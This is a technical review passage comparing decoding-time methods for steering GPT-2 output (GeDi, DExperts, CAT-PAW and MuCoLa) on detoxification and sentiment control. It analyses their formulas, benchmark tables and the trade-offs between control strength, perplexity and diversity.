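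It isn't clear how similar the filter settings were across studies. For toxicity, Krause and colleagues (2021) set ρ = 0.8, which keeps tokens until they hold 20% of the probability, while Liu and colleagues list the kept share as 80%. The 2020 version of Krause and colleagues' paper defines ρ the other way round, so the difference may only be in notation.

GeDi also applies a repetition penalty. Aspose's software documentation page *RepetitionPenalty* describes the usual procedure, which is to divide the logit of any recently used token by a fixed number. A penalty of 1.2 lowers a logit of 10 to 8.3, which cuts the token's odds against unused ones to about a fifth of their original value. A penalty of 1.05 cuts them only to about three fifths.

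In their sentiment experiment, Krause and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.2 when always taking the highest-scoring token, which is prone to loops, and 1.05 when sampling. Liu and colleagues used 1.2 when sampling. The Aspose page classes 1.2 as aggressive and recommends gentler values for breaking loops "without starving the sampler of basic words", such as "the" and "of", which a text most needs to repeat.

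### Near-perfect control of poor text

The toxicity figures below come from Liu and colleagues, except for the CoLA scores, which Kumar and colleagues added. The sentiment figures are Kumar and colleagues' own, for 20-token continuations with a class-conditional model trained on SST-2:

| Measure | GPT-2, toxicity task | GeDi, toxicity task | GPT-2, sentiment task | GeDi, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
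| Toxicity probability | 0.520 | 0.217 | | |
| Positive (SST-2 / Yelp / 15 datasets) | | | 46.7% / 47.7% / 61.3% | 99.0% / 96.3% / 99.7% |
| Perplexity | 25.45 | 60.03 | 38.6 | 268.7 |
| CoLA score | 88.3% | 85.5% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Dist-1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Dist-3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

GeDi is clearly better at reducing toxicity than FUDGE, which had a toxicity probability of 0.371. If every prompt carried the same risk, GeDi would have cut the share of toxic continuations from 2.9% to about 1%. Perplexity more than doubled, but grammaticality fell by only 3 points.

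Steering toward positive sentiment makes nearly every text positive, and Dist-1 is higher than without steering. But perplexity is seven times that of unsteered text, and the grammar classifier rejects almost half the outputs.

The high Dist-1 is probably a symptom of the same problem, since diversity scores often rise as text becomes less coherent. Function words such as "the" and "of" account for most of the repetition in normal English. The exponent disfavors them because they carry no sentiment, and the repetition penalty disfavors them after their first use. Text that skips them contains more distinct words per hundred and reads worse. Dist-3 fell at the same time, so GeDi used more different words while repeating more three-word sequences. (Shorter outputs would also raise Dist-1 and lower Dist-3, so part of the pattern could come from texts that ended early.)

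Kumar and colleagues print samples for the prompt "Once upon a time". GeDi's 20-token sample is positive in tone and continues the prompt with "unseen world through vivid mystical experience! One enjoys becoming connected with the unseen." None of GeDi's three samples for this prompt puts a comma after "time", whereas those from plain GPT-2, FUDGE and DExperts all do. A comma has no sentiment, and it would have been the first token, where the exponent has the most effect.

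Three selected samples prove little, but the perplexity scores are consistent with the same explanation. GeDi's perplexity is 11 times that of the unsteered model at 12 tokens, 7 times at 20 and 4 times at 50, which would happen if the worst damage came at the start and later tokens diluted it. The trend could also have another cause, because a single bizarre word affects the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one.

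### Why another study found a perplexity of 58

Liu and colleagues measured a much lower perplexity of 58.41 when they steered toward positive sentiment with GeDi, about twice the unsteered 29.28. Control was also weaker, with 86.01% of continuations positive on neutral prompts and only 26.80% on negative prompts. They used the same sentiment classifier that scored GeDi at 99.0% in the other study, but the prompts and training data differed.

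Liu and colleagues averaged perplexity over 187,500 continuations of sentence openings from the web, and Kumar and colleagues over only 300 continuations of stock openings. A single text with a perplexity of 60,000 would have added 200 to the smaller study's average. But outliers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all six of Kumar and colleagues' GeDi runs, covering three lengths and two training sets, had perplexities above 114. The CoLA score, which counts every text equally, was also very low.

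Liu and colleagues used the class-conditional models that GeDi's developers had released, which were trained on IMDb movie reviews. Kumar and colleagues used the small SST-2 set for training. The size of the training set doesn't seem to matter much for control, since GeDi lost only 1 or 2 percentage points when Liu and colleagues retrained it on the closely related SST-5. They do not give the perplexity of that version.

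The training objective may matter more than the data. In the 2020 version, Krause and colleagues trained the model partly to predict text and partly to classify it, and they thought learning to predict text probably kept its token probabilities realistic. Kumar and colleagues say they trained the class-conditional models they used with MuCoLa solely as classifiers. If those models also served as their GeDi baseline, they may have exaggerated the differences between tokens, and the exponent would have made this worse. Running the released IMDb models on the 15 stock prompts would show how much of the gap comes from training.

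Like Kumar and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues measured high perplexity for GeDi. They ran its public code on GPT-2 Medium and got 94.23% accuracy on sentiment with a perplexity of 169.86. Human raters gave its texts 2.60 out of 5 for fluency, the lowest rating in the comparison, while DExperts got 3.02. GeDi also had the second-highest Dist-1 and the lowest Dist-3, so its texts again combined varied words with repeated phrases.

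### The developers' own tests

Krause and colleagues report that GeDi maintains linguistic quality, and their human ratings mostly support this. They used GPT-2 XL as the base model and had annotators rate texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The results below are for nucleus sampling:

| Text | Attribute result | Fluency rating | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book prompts, unsteered | positivity 2.89 | 4.16 | 13.8 |
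| Book prompts, steered positive | positivity 3.82 | 4.35 | 17.3 |
| Book prompts, steered negative | positivity 2.04 | 3.88 | 26.7 |
| Toxicity-provoking prompts, unsteered | 49% toxic | 4.10 | |
| Toxicity-provoking prompts, steered | 16% toxic | 4.07 | |

GeDi's text stayed fluent under positive steering and detoxification but became somewhat less fluent under negative steering. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, Liu and colleagues' raters judged GeDi's continuations much less fluent than those of DExperts and less relevant to the prompt.

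The book experiment was also an easier test for GeDi than the later ones. Each prompt was at least 150 characters long, which gave the base model more context to establish the grammar. The printed samples are a paragraph long, so a bad start matters less, and sampling used the milder repetition penalty of 1.05. GeDi could therefore get good ratings here and still score poorly on 20 tokens generated after "Once upon a time".

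In a larger automatic test, Krause and colleagues sampled 10 continuations per prompt from *RealToxicityPrompts*. GeDi lowered the toxicity probability from 0.25 to 0.04 on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so GeDi would give little protection to an application whose users type abuse.

GeDi's claim about speed is easier to confirm. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM, so GeDi was about 33 times as fast as PPLM. Liu and colleagues found a greater relative slowdown with the smaller GPT-2 Large, where GeDi raised the time per continuation from 0.094 to 0.276 seconds. The class-conditional model, based on GPT-2 Medium, adds a fixed amount of computation, so the relative slowdown shrinks as the base model grows.

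A tiny classifier that scores each candidate token separately could be nearly as fast as GeDi. Krause and colleagues tried one, but only 73% of the texts it guided had the right sentiment, compared with 96% for GeDi.

### A chatbot that keeps changing the subject

Steering toward a class can also make a model overuse a few words. In tests of topic control, *Attribute Alignment* (2021) found that GeDi often inserted words like "Palestinian" into texts about world news, regardless of the prompt. The paper's own system scored on average more than 10 points higher than GeDi on Dist-n.

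GeDi lost far more diversity in the toxicity test in *CLICK* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) than in Liu and colleagues' test, where its Dist-3 fell by only 0.02. In *CLICK*, GeDi reduced the toxicity probability to 0.187, compared with 0.450 for a model fine-tuned on non-toxic dialogue and 0.303 for DExperts. But its Dist-2 was 0.14 and its Dist-3 was 0.15, compared with 0.40 and 0.46 for the fine-tuned model.

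Zheng and colleagues used a very different set-up. They steered BlenderBot, a conversational model, rather than GPT-2. The prompts were dialogues in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and a classifier trained on those dialogues judged the results. The exponent ω was lower, at 20, so a higher ω cannot explain the collapse.

The sample replies suggest a simpler cause. GeDi repeatedly answers "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and then proposes a topic, such as the Strokes or "Barbie Girl". The other systems sometimes give this reply too, so it was already likely for BlenderBot. Because it is safe in any conversation, a method that rewards safe tokens will consistently favor it. Twenty-five copies of that 16-word reply, differing only in a two-word topic, would have a Dist-3 of about 0.155, very close to GeDi's score. GeDi's outputs stayed varied with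 GPT-2, probably because GPT-2 has no comparable all-purpose reply when it continues a web page.

The problem was hard to detect from perplexity. GeDi's perplexity was 7.10, between 5.23 for the fine-tuned model and 8.92 for DExperts, whose replies were almost as varied as the fine-tuned model's.

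## DExperts: adding an expert model and subtracting an anti-expert

GeDi turns two predictions into a class probability and raises it to a high power, which makes its preferences extreme. DExperts, short for Decoding-time Experts, combines logits directly instead. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on text with the desired attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite attribute. At each step, DExperts subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and adds the difference to the base model's logits.

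### The formula as a sum and as a product

All three models read the same text. With $z$ for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the expert's and $z^-$ for the anti-expert's, the next-token distribution is

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so an equivalent form is

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

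Suppose the expert assigns a token twice the probability that the anti-expert does. At α = 2, the setting for toxicity, the token's weight grows by a factor of $2^2 = 4$. At α = 3.2, the setting for sentiment, it grows by a factor of $2^{3.2}$, or about 9.2. A token with the same probability under both models keeps its weight. At α = 0, the expert and anti-expert have no effect on the text, yet *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* lists that value for a DExperts run that scored 50.41% on sentiment.

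The ratio can affect words that are harmless in themselves. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is a toxic word, but the anti-expert gives more weight to "her", which could lead to a description of violence. In their slides, DExperts continues with "the car keys off the hook" instead.

DExperts uses a much smaller exponent than GeDi. If an expert and an anti-expert gave the probabilities in Zhong and colleagues' example, "The painting", DExperts would raise the odds of "good" relative to "of" by a factor of about 280 at α = 2 and 8,000 at α = 3.2, compared with more than 300 billion for GeDi. If the base model made "of" 1,000 times likelier than "good", "of" would still be the likelier word at α = 2 but not at α = 3.2.

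### Choosing the candidates before steering

Even a mild exponent can make nonsensical, low-probability tokens likely. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.0001, and the expert gives it 20 times the probability that the anti-expert does. Ratios like this can arise by accident when both probabilities are tiny. At α = 3.2, the token's weight grows by a factor of about 14,600, to 1.46, which is more than the combined weight of all the other tokens before steering.

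DExperts prevents this by taking the nucleus from the base model before steering (with $p = 0.9$), which also kept "purple" out of the earlier toy example.

The early cut also limits control, because steering can only reweight words that are already likely under the base model. After "Thank you very", the nucleus may contain only "much", so α has no effect. This is good for fixed phrases, but after a bleak opening the nucleus may contain few words that could lead to a cheerful continuation.

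### Toxicity

For the toxicity models, Liu and colleagues used public comments that human annotators had labeled. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert from 1.4 million that none had. They tried small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 as the expert and anti-expert, always with GPT-2 Large as the base model:

| System | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Perplexity |
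|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 40.61 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 0.302 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.51 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 0.314 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 32.41 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 52.02 |

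If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the large version of DExperts would have cut the share of toxic continuations from 2.9% to about 0.5%, and GeDi would have cut it to about 1%. DExperts raised perplexity by about a quarter, while GeDi more than doubled it. Diversity scores hardly changed.

The non-toxic expert achieves little when it generates text by itself. Most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two fine-tuned models. Both were trained on the same kind of comments, so the subtraction cancels out whatever is typical of comments in general, much as "cinematic" cancels out in GeDi.

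The small pair removed slightly more toxicity than the large pair but raised perplexity by twice as much. Liu and colleagues don't explain why. Smaller models may make noisier predictions, and the exponent would amplify the noise. In practice, this difference matters less than being able to steer a large model with small ones. The small version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the base model has 774 million.

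The method also needs little data and no access to the base model's internals. Fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes, reduced average maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an API. The API returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but the toxicity probability still fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

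### Subtracting without adding

Non-toxic examples may be hard to collect, so Liu and colleagues also tested a version with only an anti-expert. It uses the base model in place of the expert, which changes the formula to

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z^-\big)$$

At α = 2 this is three times the base model's logits minus twice the anti-expert's. The toxicity probability of 0.191 is still lower than GeDi's, but perplexity doubles and Dist-3 falls from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to a "less effective contrast" between the base model and the anti-expert. The anti-expert differs from the base model in being toxic and in writing like an online commenter. Without an expert to cancel the second difference, the formula also penalizes harmless features of comments.

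Part of the fall in Dist-3 may be due to short texts. Every two-word sequence also begins a three-word sequence unless it appears only at the end of a text, so Dist-2 can exceed Dist-3 by at most 1 divided by the average number of words per text. The gap here is 0.07, so the texts averaged at most roughly 14 words. They were probably much shorter, because the gap reaches its limit only if no pair of words has two different continuations. By comparison, a full 20-token text has about 16 words, and unsteered GPT-2 has no gap. Shorter texts have a lower maximum Dist-3, so the score probably overstates the loss of variety.

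### Sentiment

For sentiment, the expert and the anti-expert each learned from fewer than 5,000 movie reviews in SST-5. Fine-tuning even the large versions took about three minutes each. These are the results for steering toward positive text:

| System | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.02% | 0.00% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 29.28 |
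| GPT-2 retrained on positive web text | 77.24% | 14.17% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 30.52 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.83% | 43.80% | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 64.32 |
| DExperts, small | 94.57% | 31.64% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 42.08 |
| DExperts, large | 94.46% | 36.42% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 45.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.72% | 4.43% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 46.00 |

DExperts makes nearly every continuation of a neutral prompt positive, but almost two thirds of its continuations of negative prompts are still negative. Perplexity rises by more than half, a bigger increase than on the toxicity task, while the Dist scores again barely change.

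The positive expert alone does better than DExperts on negative prompts, but it tends to write about films whatever the subject. Liu and colleagues gave it the opening "Trust in automation can only evolve from", and it continued with "the emotions and ideas in the heart of the story". DExperts continued with text about experience and research that help businesses build relationships. DExperts is restricted to tokens in the base model's nucleus, which keeps the text on its subject but may also be why it continues fewer negative prompts positively.

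Steering away from negative text without an expert works poorly, especially on negative prompts. A text can avoid sounding negative by being neutral, so the anti-expert gives little guidance toward anything positive. (Liu and colleagues used a lower α of 2.0 for this version, which may also have weakened it.)

In the other direction, 64% of the large version's continuations of positive prompts were negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to steer a positive prompt toward negative sentiment than the reverse.

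Liu and colleagues describe the sentiment classifier used for scoring as a model trained on SST-5, which also supplied the experts' training data. This overlap could inflate DExperts' scores. It can't explain much of the lead over GeDi, though, because GeDi did slightly worse when they retrained it on SST-5.

### What human raters noticed

Liu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of continuations. The toxicity study used 120 prompts and 960 pairs, with three raters for each pair. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent. A modest difference is expected because most unsteered continuations are already harmless, so many pairs were almost certain to tie. Raters also picked DExperts as less toxic more often than they picked PPLM, GeDi or a version of GPT-2 retrained on non-toxic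 web text.

The sentiment study used 90 prompts and 1,200 pairs. When the task was to turn negative prompts positive, raters found DExperts more positive, more fluent and more relevant to the prompt than every alternative, including unsteered GPT-2. When the task was reversed, they preferred its sentiment over that of unsteered GPT-2 and three of the other systems 62–78% of the time, and only GeDi came close.

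These ratings seem to conflict with perplexity, which was far higher for DExperts than for unsteered text on the sentiment task. Krause and colleagues saw the same conflict when they used GeDi to steer text from book prompts toward positive sentiment, and perplexity and fluency ratings both rose. Perhaps people like cheerful text and rate it as more fluent. Or moderate increases in perplexity may reflect less common wording that readers don't mind. Either way, a rise in perplexity from 29 to 46 doesn't by itself show that the text has become worse to read.

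### Running time

DExperts runs three models for every token. For a continuation of up to 20 tokens, it took 0.186 seconds with the small expert and anti-expert, 0.240 with the medium pair and 0.334 with the large pair. GPT-2 Large alone took 0.094 seconds, GeDi took 0.276 and PPLM took 25.39.

### How far to turn up α

To choose α for sentiment, Liu and colleagues steered continuations of 1,000 neutral prompts at values from −3.4 to 3.4 (negative values steer toward negative text) and plotted the share of positive texts against perplexity. The trade-off was smooth. They chose ±3.2 because the curve flattens there, so further losses of fluency bring smaller changes in sentiment. For toxicity, they tried values from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 prompts, found a similar curve and chose 2.0. Their published commands use the same settings.

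Both sweeps end just above the chosen value, so they show little about the effects of stronger steering. They also track only perplexity, so they don't show whether diversity declined as steering strength increased. The stopping point was chosen by eye. This is still normal in activation steering, where *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of strength as "largely heuristic".

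Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) replicated DExperts in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, steering GPT-2 Small with Liu and colleagues' small expert and anti-expert. They found the text repetitive at α = 2.0, so they lowered α to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.2. With one continuation per prompt, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.2% to zero.

A perfect score could occur by chance. Liu and colleagues' results with the small pair imply that at least 0.5% of continuations were toxic. At that rate, a sample of 300 texts would contain no toxic ones about 22% of the time, and Surana and colleagues say only that they used "a subset" of the prompts, without giving its size. The repetition penalty may also have changed the result, since they list it only for the steered runs.

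Surana and colleagues then tried prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs. They found that 98.5% of the outputs counted as safe, and took the shortfall from 100% as a sign of weakness against implicit hate speech. That may be right, because the anti-expert learned mostly from openly abusive comments. But they report no score for the unsteered model on the same prompts, so the 1.5% unsafe rate could be a large improvement or none. Perspective API also has trouble recognizing implicit hate, so the true rate of harmful outputs could be higher.

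Steering made generation about 10 times slower in this replication, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Three models of equal size should take about three times as long as one, so most of the slowdown probably comes from the implementation. The ToxiGen prompts took 3.2 seconds. Surana and colleagues suggest that DExperts needs more computation for difficult prompts, but the formula requires the same computation for every token, whatever the prompt. The ToxiGen outputs could be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which would account for nearly all of the extra time.

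### Four systems across a range of strengths

Comparing systems at one setting each can mislead, because a system may look fluent only because its developers steered it weakly. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) applied PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts to GPT-2 Medium and varied the strength of each from zero to just below the point where the text broke down. For positive sentiment, they generated 50 texts at every setting from each of two negative openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful".

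They measured positivity as the probability of positive sentiment according to a classifier trained on IMDb reviews. They then plotted perplexity against positivity and fitted a straight line to a smooth part of each curve. A slope of 65 means that raising positivity by 10 percentage points adds about 6.5 to perplexity.

| System | Candidates per step | Unsteered perplexity | Average perplexity, all strengths | Average positivity | Slope |
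|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 10 | 21.8 | 40.7 | 47.6% | 137 |
| GeDi | 100 | 45.6 | 51.1 | 50.3% | 82 |
| FUDGE | 200 | 58.0 | 64.3 | 43.6% | 72 |
| DExperts | 100 | 45.6 | 56.8 | 51.5% | 65 |

Perplexity rises with control in all four systems, by far the most in PPLM. The order of the others is less certain. Perplexity rises less steeply in DExperts than in GeDi, but DExperts averages 11 points above the unsteered level while GeDi averages only 5, for about the same positivity. The averages depend on which steering strengths the experimenters sampled, and the slopes depend on which part of the curve they fitted. In a second test with Dathathri and colleagues' 15 stock prompts, FUDGE had the gentlest slope, at 54, followed by DExperts at 68.

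Steering barely changed average diversity. Across all strengths, mean Dist-3 was 0.89 for GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, the same as without steering, and 0.81 for PPLM, compared with 0.82 without steering. These averages include the weak settings, so diversity could still have dropped at the strongest ones.

The unsteered perplexities support the suspicion that a narrow choice of candidates, not the steering, caused FUDGE's low perplexity in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Unsteered GPT-2 Medium had a perplexity of 58.0 when it sampled from 200 candidates and 21.8 when it sampled from 10, and Dist-1 fell from 0.36 to 0.27. FUDGE itself raised perplexity in both of Gu and colleagues' sentiment tests, including the second, where every system sampled from 10 candidates.

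### Varying the strength from word to word

Gu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to applying the same steering strength at every position. In their example, PPLM was used to steer a text about "The potato" toward military topics. After "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely next words concerned crops and vegetables, but strong steering made "war" the most likely. The text then called the potato one of the first "war weapons" and soon degenerated into "it was war war for war".

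Their remedy, CAT-PAW, multiplies the control strength at each step by a factor

$$f = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid x_{<t})$$

where $W$ is a list of keywords for the attribute, $P$ is the base model's probability and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 0.05 and α is 1. If the keywords together have a probability of 1%, $f$ is 0.2, and a token with an expert-to-anti-expert ratio of 2 gains a factor of only 1.15 instead of 2. At 5% the steering works at full strength, and above that it grows stronger, up to a cap.

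In the potato example, the factor suppresses the military bias after "first", and the text continues with "major crops". A sentence later, the text reaches "the British", after which "army" and "navy" are already likely under GPT-2. The steering takes effect there, and the text mentions the navy.

For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words. After "The fruit", the base model would probably write a neutral word such as "tastes", so the steering stays weak. After "The fruit tastes", the next word is likely to express an opinion, so the steering becomes stronger and can replace "awful" with "delicious". For toxicity, the list contains toxic words, so the system steers strongly only where the base model is about to write one.

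On the two bleak prompts, this lowered the slope from 137 to 57 for PPLM, from 82 to 36 for GeDi, from 72 to 18 for FUDGE and from 65 to 30 for DExperts. It also improved detoxification in a test with two prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Averaged across all strengths, the toxicity score of DExperts' texts barely changed (41% before, 39% after), while perplexity fell from 24.4 to 20.2, close to the 19.6 of unsteered text.

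The gain is smaller at each system's best setting, which Gu and colleagues picked for its balance of control and fluency. DExperts' positivity rose from 64.7% to 64.9%, its perplexity fell from 59.4 to 57.0, and its human fluency rating rose only from 3.46 to 3.48 out of 5. FUDGE gained more, with positivity up from 52.3% to 58.4% and slightly lower perplexity. DExperts may have less to gain because its early cut already weakens the steering when few words are plausible under the base model.

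CAT-PAW depends on its keyword lists. Military topics were difficult because words like "tank", "company" and "win" also have everyday meanings. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no list of words could capture a style such as clickbait. They also trained a small network to predict where sentiment words belong, but the simple list usually did better, perhaps because the network's automatically generated training labels were noisy.

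## MuCoLa: sampling a whole passage under a threshold

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts change the next token's probabilities at every step, even when the text is already harmless or positive. Kumar and colleagues' system, MuCoLa, revises a complete passage until a classifier's score falls within a set limit. After that, the limit should no longer affect the passage, which should read like something the base model might have written unsteered.

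### A limit instead of a weight

Formally, MuCoLa aims for

$$y \sim P(y \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x, y) \le \varepsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation, $P$ the base model, $f_i$ a score that should be low, and $\varepsilon_i$ its threshold. For detoxification, $f$ is a steering classifier's toxicity probability and ε is 0.01.

Suppose that only three continuations are possible and the goal is positive sentiment (all numbers invented). The last three columns give the resulting probabilities under Bayes' rule, under Bayes' rule with the classifier's estimate raised to the 30th power, and under a threshold that requires a score of at least 0.9:

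| Continuation | Base model | Chance it is positive | Bayes' rule | 30th power | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.30 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.95 | 51% | 47% | 75% |
| C | 10% | 0.99 | 18% | 53% | 25% |

Plain Bayes' rule still produces A, which is mostly negative, a third of the time. The large exponent eliminates A, but it also makes C more likely than B, even though B is almost as positive and three times as likely under the base model. The threshold removes A and keeps B three times as likely as C.

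A threshold such as "toxicity probability below 1%" is also easier to interpret than a weight such as "α = 2", and a user can add a second threshold without having to readjust the first.

### From random tokens to a finished passage

MuCoLa searches for a passage that is both likely and within the limit. A language model represents each token as a vector called an embedding, which has 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large. Unlike a discrete token, an embedding can be adjusted slightly in any direction, and the model's gradients show which direction helps most.

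The user fixes the length of the passage in advance. The program fills every position with the embedding of a random token and scores the whole passage with an energy function:

$$\mathcal{E}(y) = -\log P(y \mid x) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(f_i(x, y) - \varepsilon_i\big)$$

The first term is low for text that the base model considers likely. The second adds a penalty for every broken limit, scaled by a multiplier $\lambda_i$. The program then updates all positions at once:

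$$e^{t} = \text{Proj}\Big(e^{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{E}(e^{t-1}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\; z^t\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the sequence of embeddings, η the step size, $z$ random noise and β the amount of noise. Each update has three parts:

1. The gradient term moves every embedding in the direction that lowers the energy.
2. The noise term adds a random displacement, so that different runs end in different passages.
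3. The projection, Proj, replaces each displaced vector with the nearest embedding of a real token.

Physicists call the first two parts Langevin dynamics, which describes particles that drift toward lower energy while random collisions jostle them. The third part, the projection, matters because a vector between two token embeddings can have low energy without corresponding to any token. When Kumar and colleagues left out the projection, most low-energy solutions were garbled text.

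The multipliers start at zero and change every 20 steps by the amount $f_i - \varepsilon_i$, but never drop below zero. If the passage has a toxicity probability of 0.40 and the limit is 0.01, λ rises by 0.39, and it keeps rising until the classifier's gradient outweighs the language model's. Once the passage meets the limit, the difference turns negative and λ shrinks back toward zero, where only the base model's term remains. (The actual program compares logarithms of probabilities and dampens the changes, so its numbers differ.)

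A run lasts up to 250 steps. Over the first 100, the noise β falls from 5.0 to 0.05, so the search begins with large random jumps and ends with small corrections. If the passage meets all limits and stops changing, the program gradually increases the step size for 40 steps to check that it has settled. A run that never settles returns the most likely passage among those that recurred at least five times. If no passage did, the program restarts. If the restarts fail, it returns an unsteered nucleus sample with $p = 0.96$, whether or not that meets the limits.

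Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the toxicity and sentiment runs ended this way. MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time on a deliberately contradictory task, which required positive text containing a word associated with negative text, or the reverse.

The gradients pass through GPT-2's embeddings, so the steering classifier has to accept those embeddings as input, which off-the-shelf classifiers do not. The researchers therefore took RoBERTa, a standard model for classifying text, replaced its embedding table with GPT-2 Large's, and fine-tuned the model. They trained the toxicity classifier on the same collection of public comments as DExperts, and it reached about 93% accuracy on held-out comments.

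### Toxicity: the closest perplexity, with a smaller lead than the table suggests

The full comparison covers 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each:

| System | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | CoLA score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 88.3% | 25.45 |
| GPT-2 retrained on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 91.2% | 31.21 |
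| FUDGE | 0.371 | 0.437 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 88.5% | 12.97 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 85.5% | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 89.8% | 38.20 |
| MuCoLa | 0.088 | 0.308 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 88.2% | 29.92 |

MuCoLa has the lowest toxicity probability and the perplexity closest to that of unsteered text. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 0.4% of MuCoLa's continuations would be toxic, compared with 0.5% for DExperts and 2.9% without steering. Grammaticality is unchanged and diversity drops slightly.

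DExperts has a slightly lower average maximum toxicity than MuCoLa, even though it produces a toxic text for more prompts. MuCoLa's threshold could explain this, because it rules out toxic continuations but doesn't push acceptable ones to be milder, whereas DExperts pushes every token away from toxicity.

MuCoLa's lead in perplexity depends on which version of DExperts it is compared with. The DExperts row in the table matches the results that Liu and colleagues had published for their small version. Compared with their large version, which had a perplexity of 32.41, MuCoLa still does better on both toxicity measures, but its perplexity advantage shrinks from 8.3 points to 2.5 and its text is slightly less diverse.

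The table's caption also contains an error: it gives GPT-2's perplexity as 38.6, while the table has 25.45. This affects the ranking, which is by distance from GPT-2. With 38.6 as the reference, DExperts would match GPT-2 almost exactly and MuCoLa would be nearly 9 points off. The table is probably right, because Liu and colleagues reported 25.45 for these prompts, and 38.6 is GPT-2's perplexity on the sentiment task.

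### Sentiment: good control, with fewer different words

For sentiment, Kumar and colleagues tried several kinds of steering model in MuCoLa. They used a classifier trained on SST-2 or on Yelp reviews, and in another version they required the text to satisfy both classifiers at once. They also used the types of model that guide GeDi and DExperts, requiring only that the text be more probable under the positive label or model than under the negative one. The last version needed no training because they described the desired label to GPT-2 in ordinary words.

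The results below are for 20-token continuations of the 15 stock prompts. The "positive" column lists the results from three external classifiers, trained on SST-2, Yelp and 15 datasets respectively.

| System | Training data | Positive | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | CoLA score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | none | 46.7% / 47.7% / 61.3% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 78.7% | 38.6 |
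| GPT-2 retrained on positive text | SST-2 | 73.6% / 70.0% / 78.3% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 70.7% | 76.9 |
| FUDGE | SST-2 | 67.6% / 63.0% / 79.3% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 94.0% | 10.3 |
| GeDi | SST-2 | 99.0% / 96.3% / 99.7% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 54.0% | 268.7 |
| DExperts | SST-2 | 91.2% / 83.4% / 95.4% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 81.6% | 55.4 |
| MuCoLa, one classifier | SST-2 | 84.6% / 77.5% / 88.0% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 80.8% | 27.9 |
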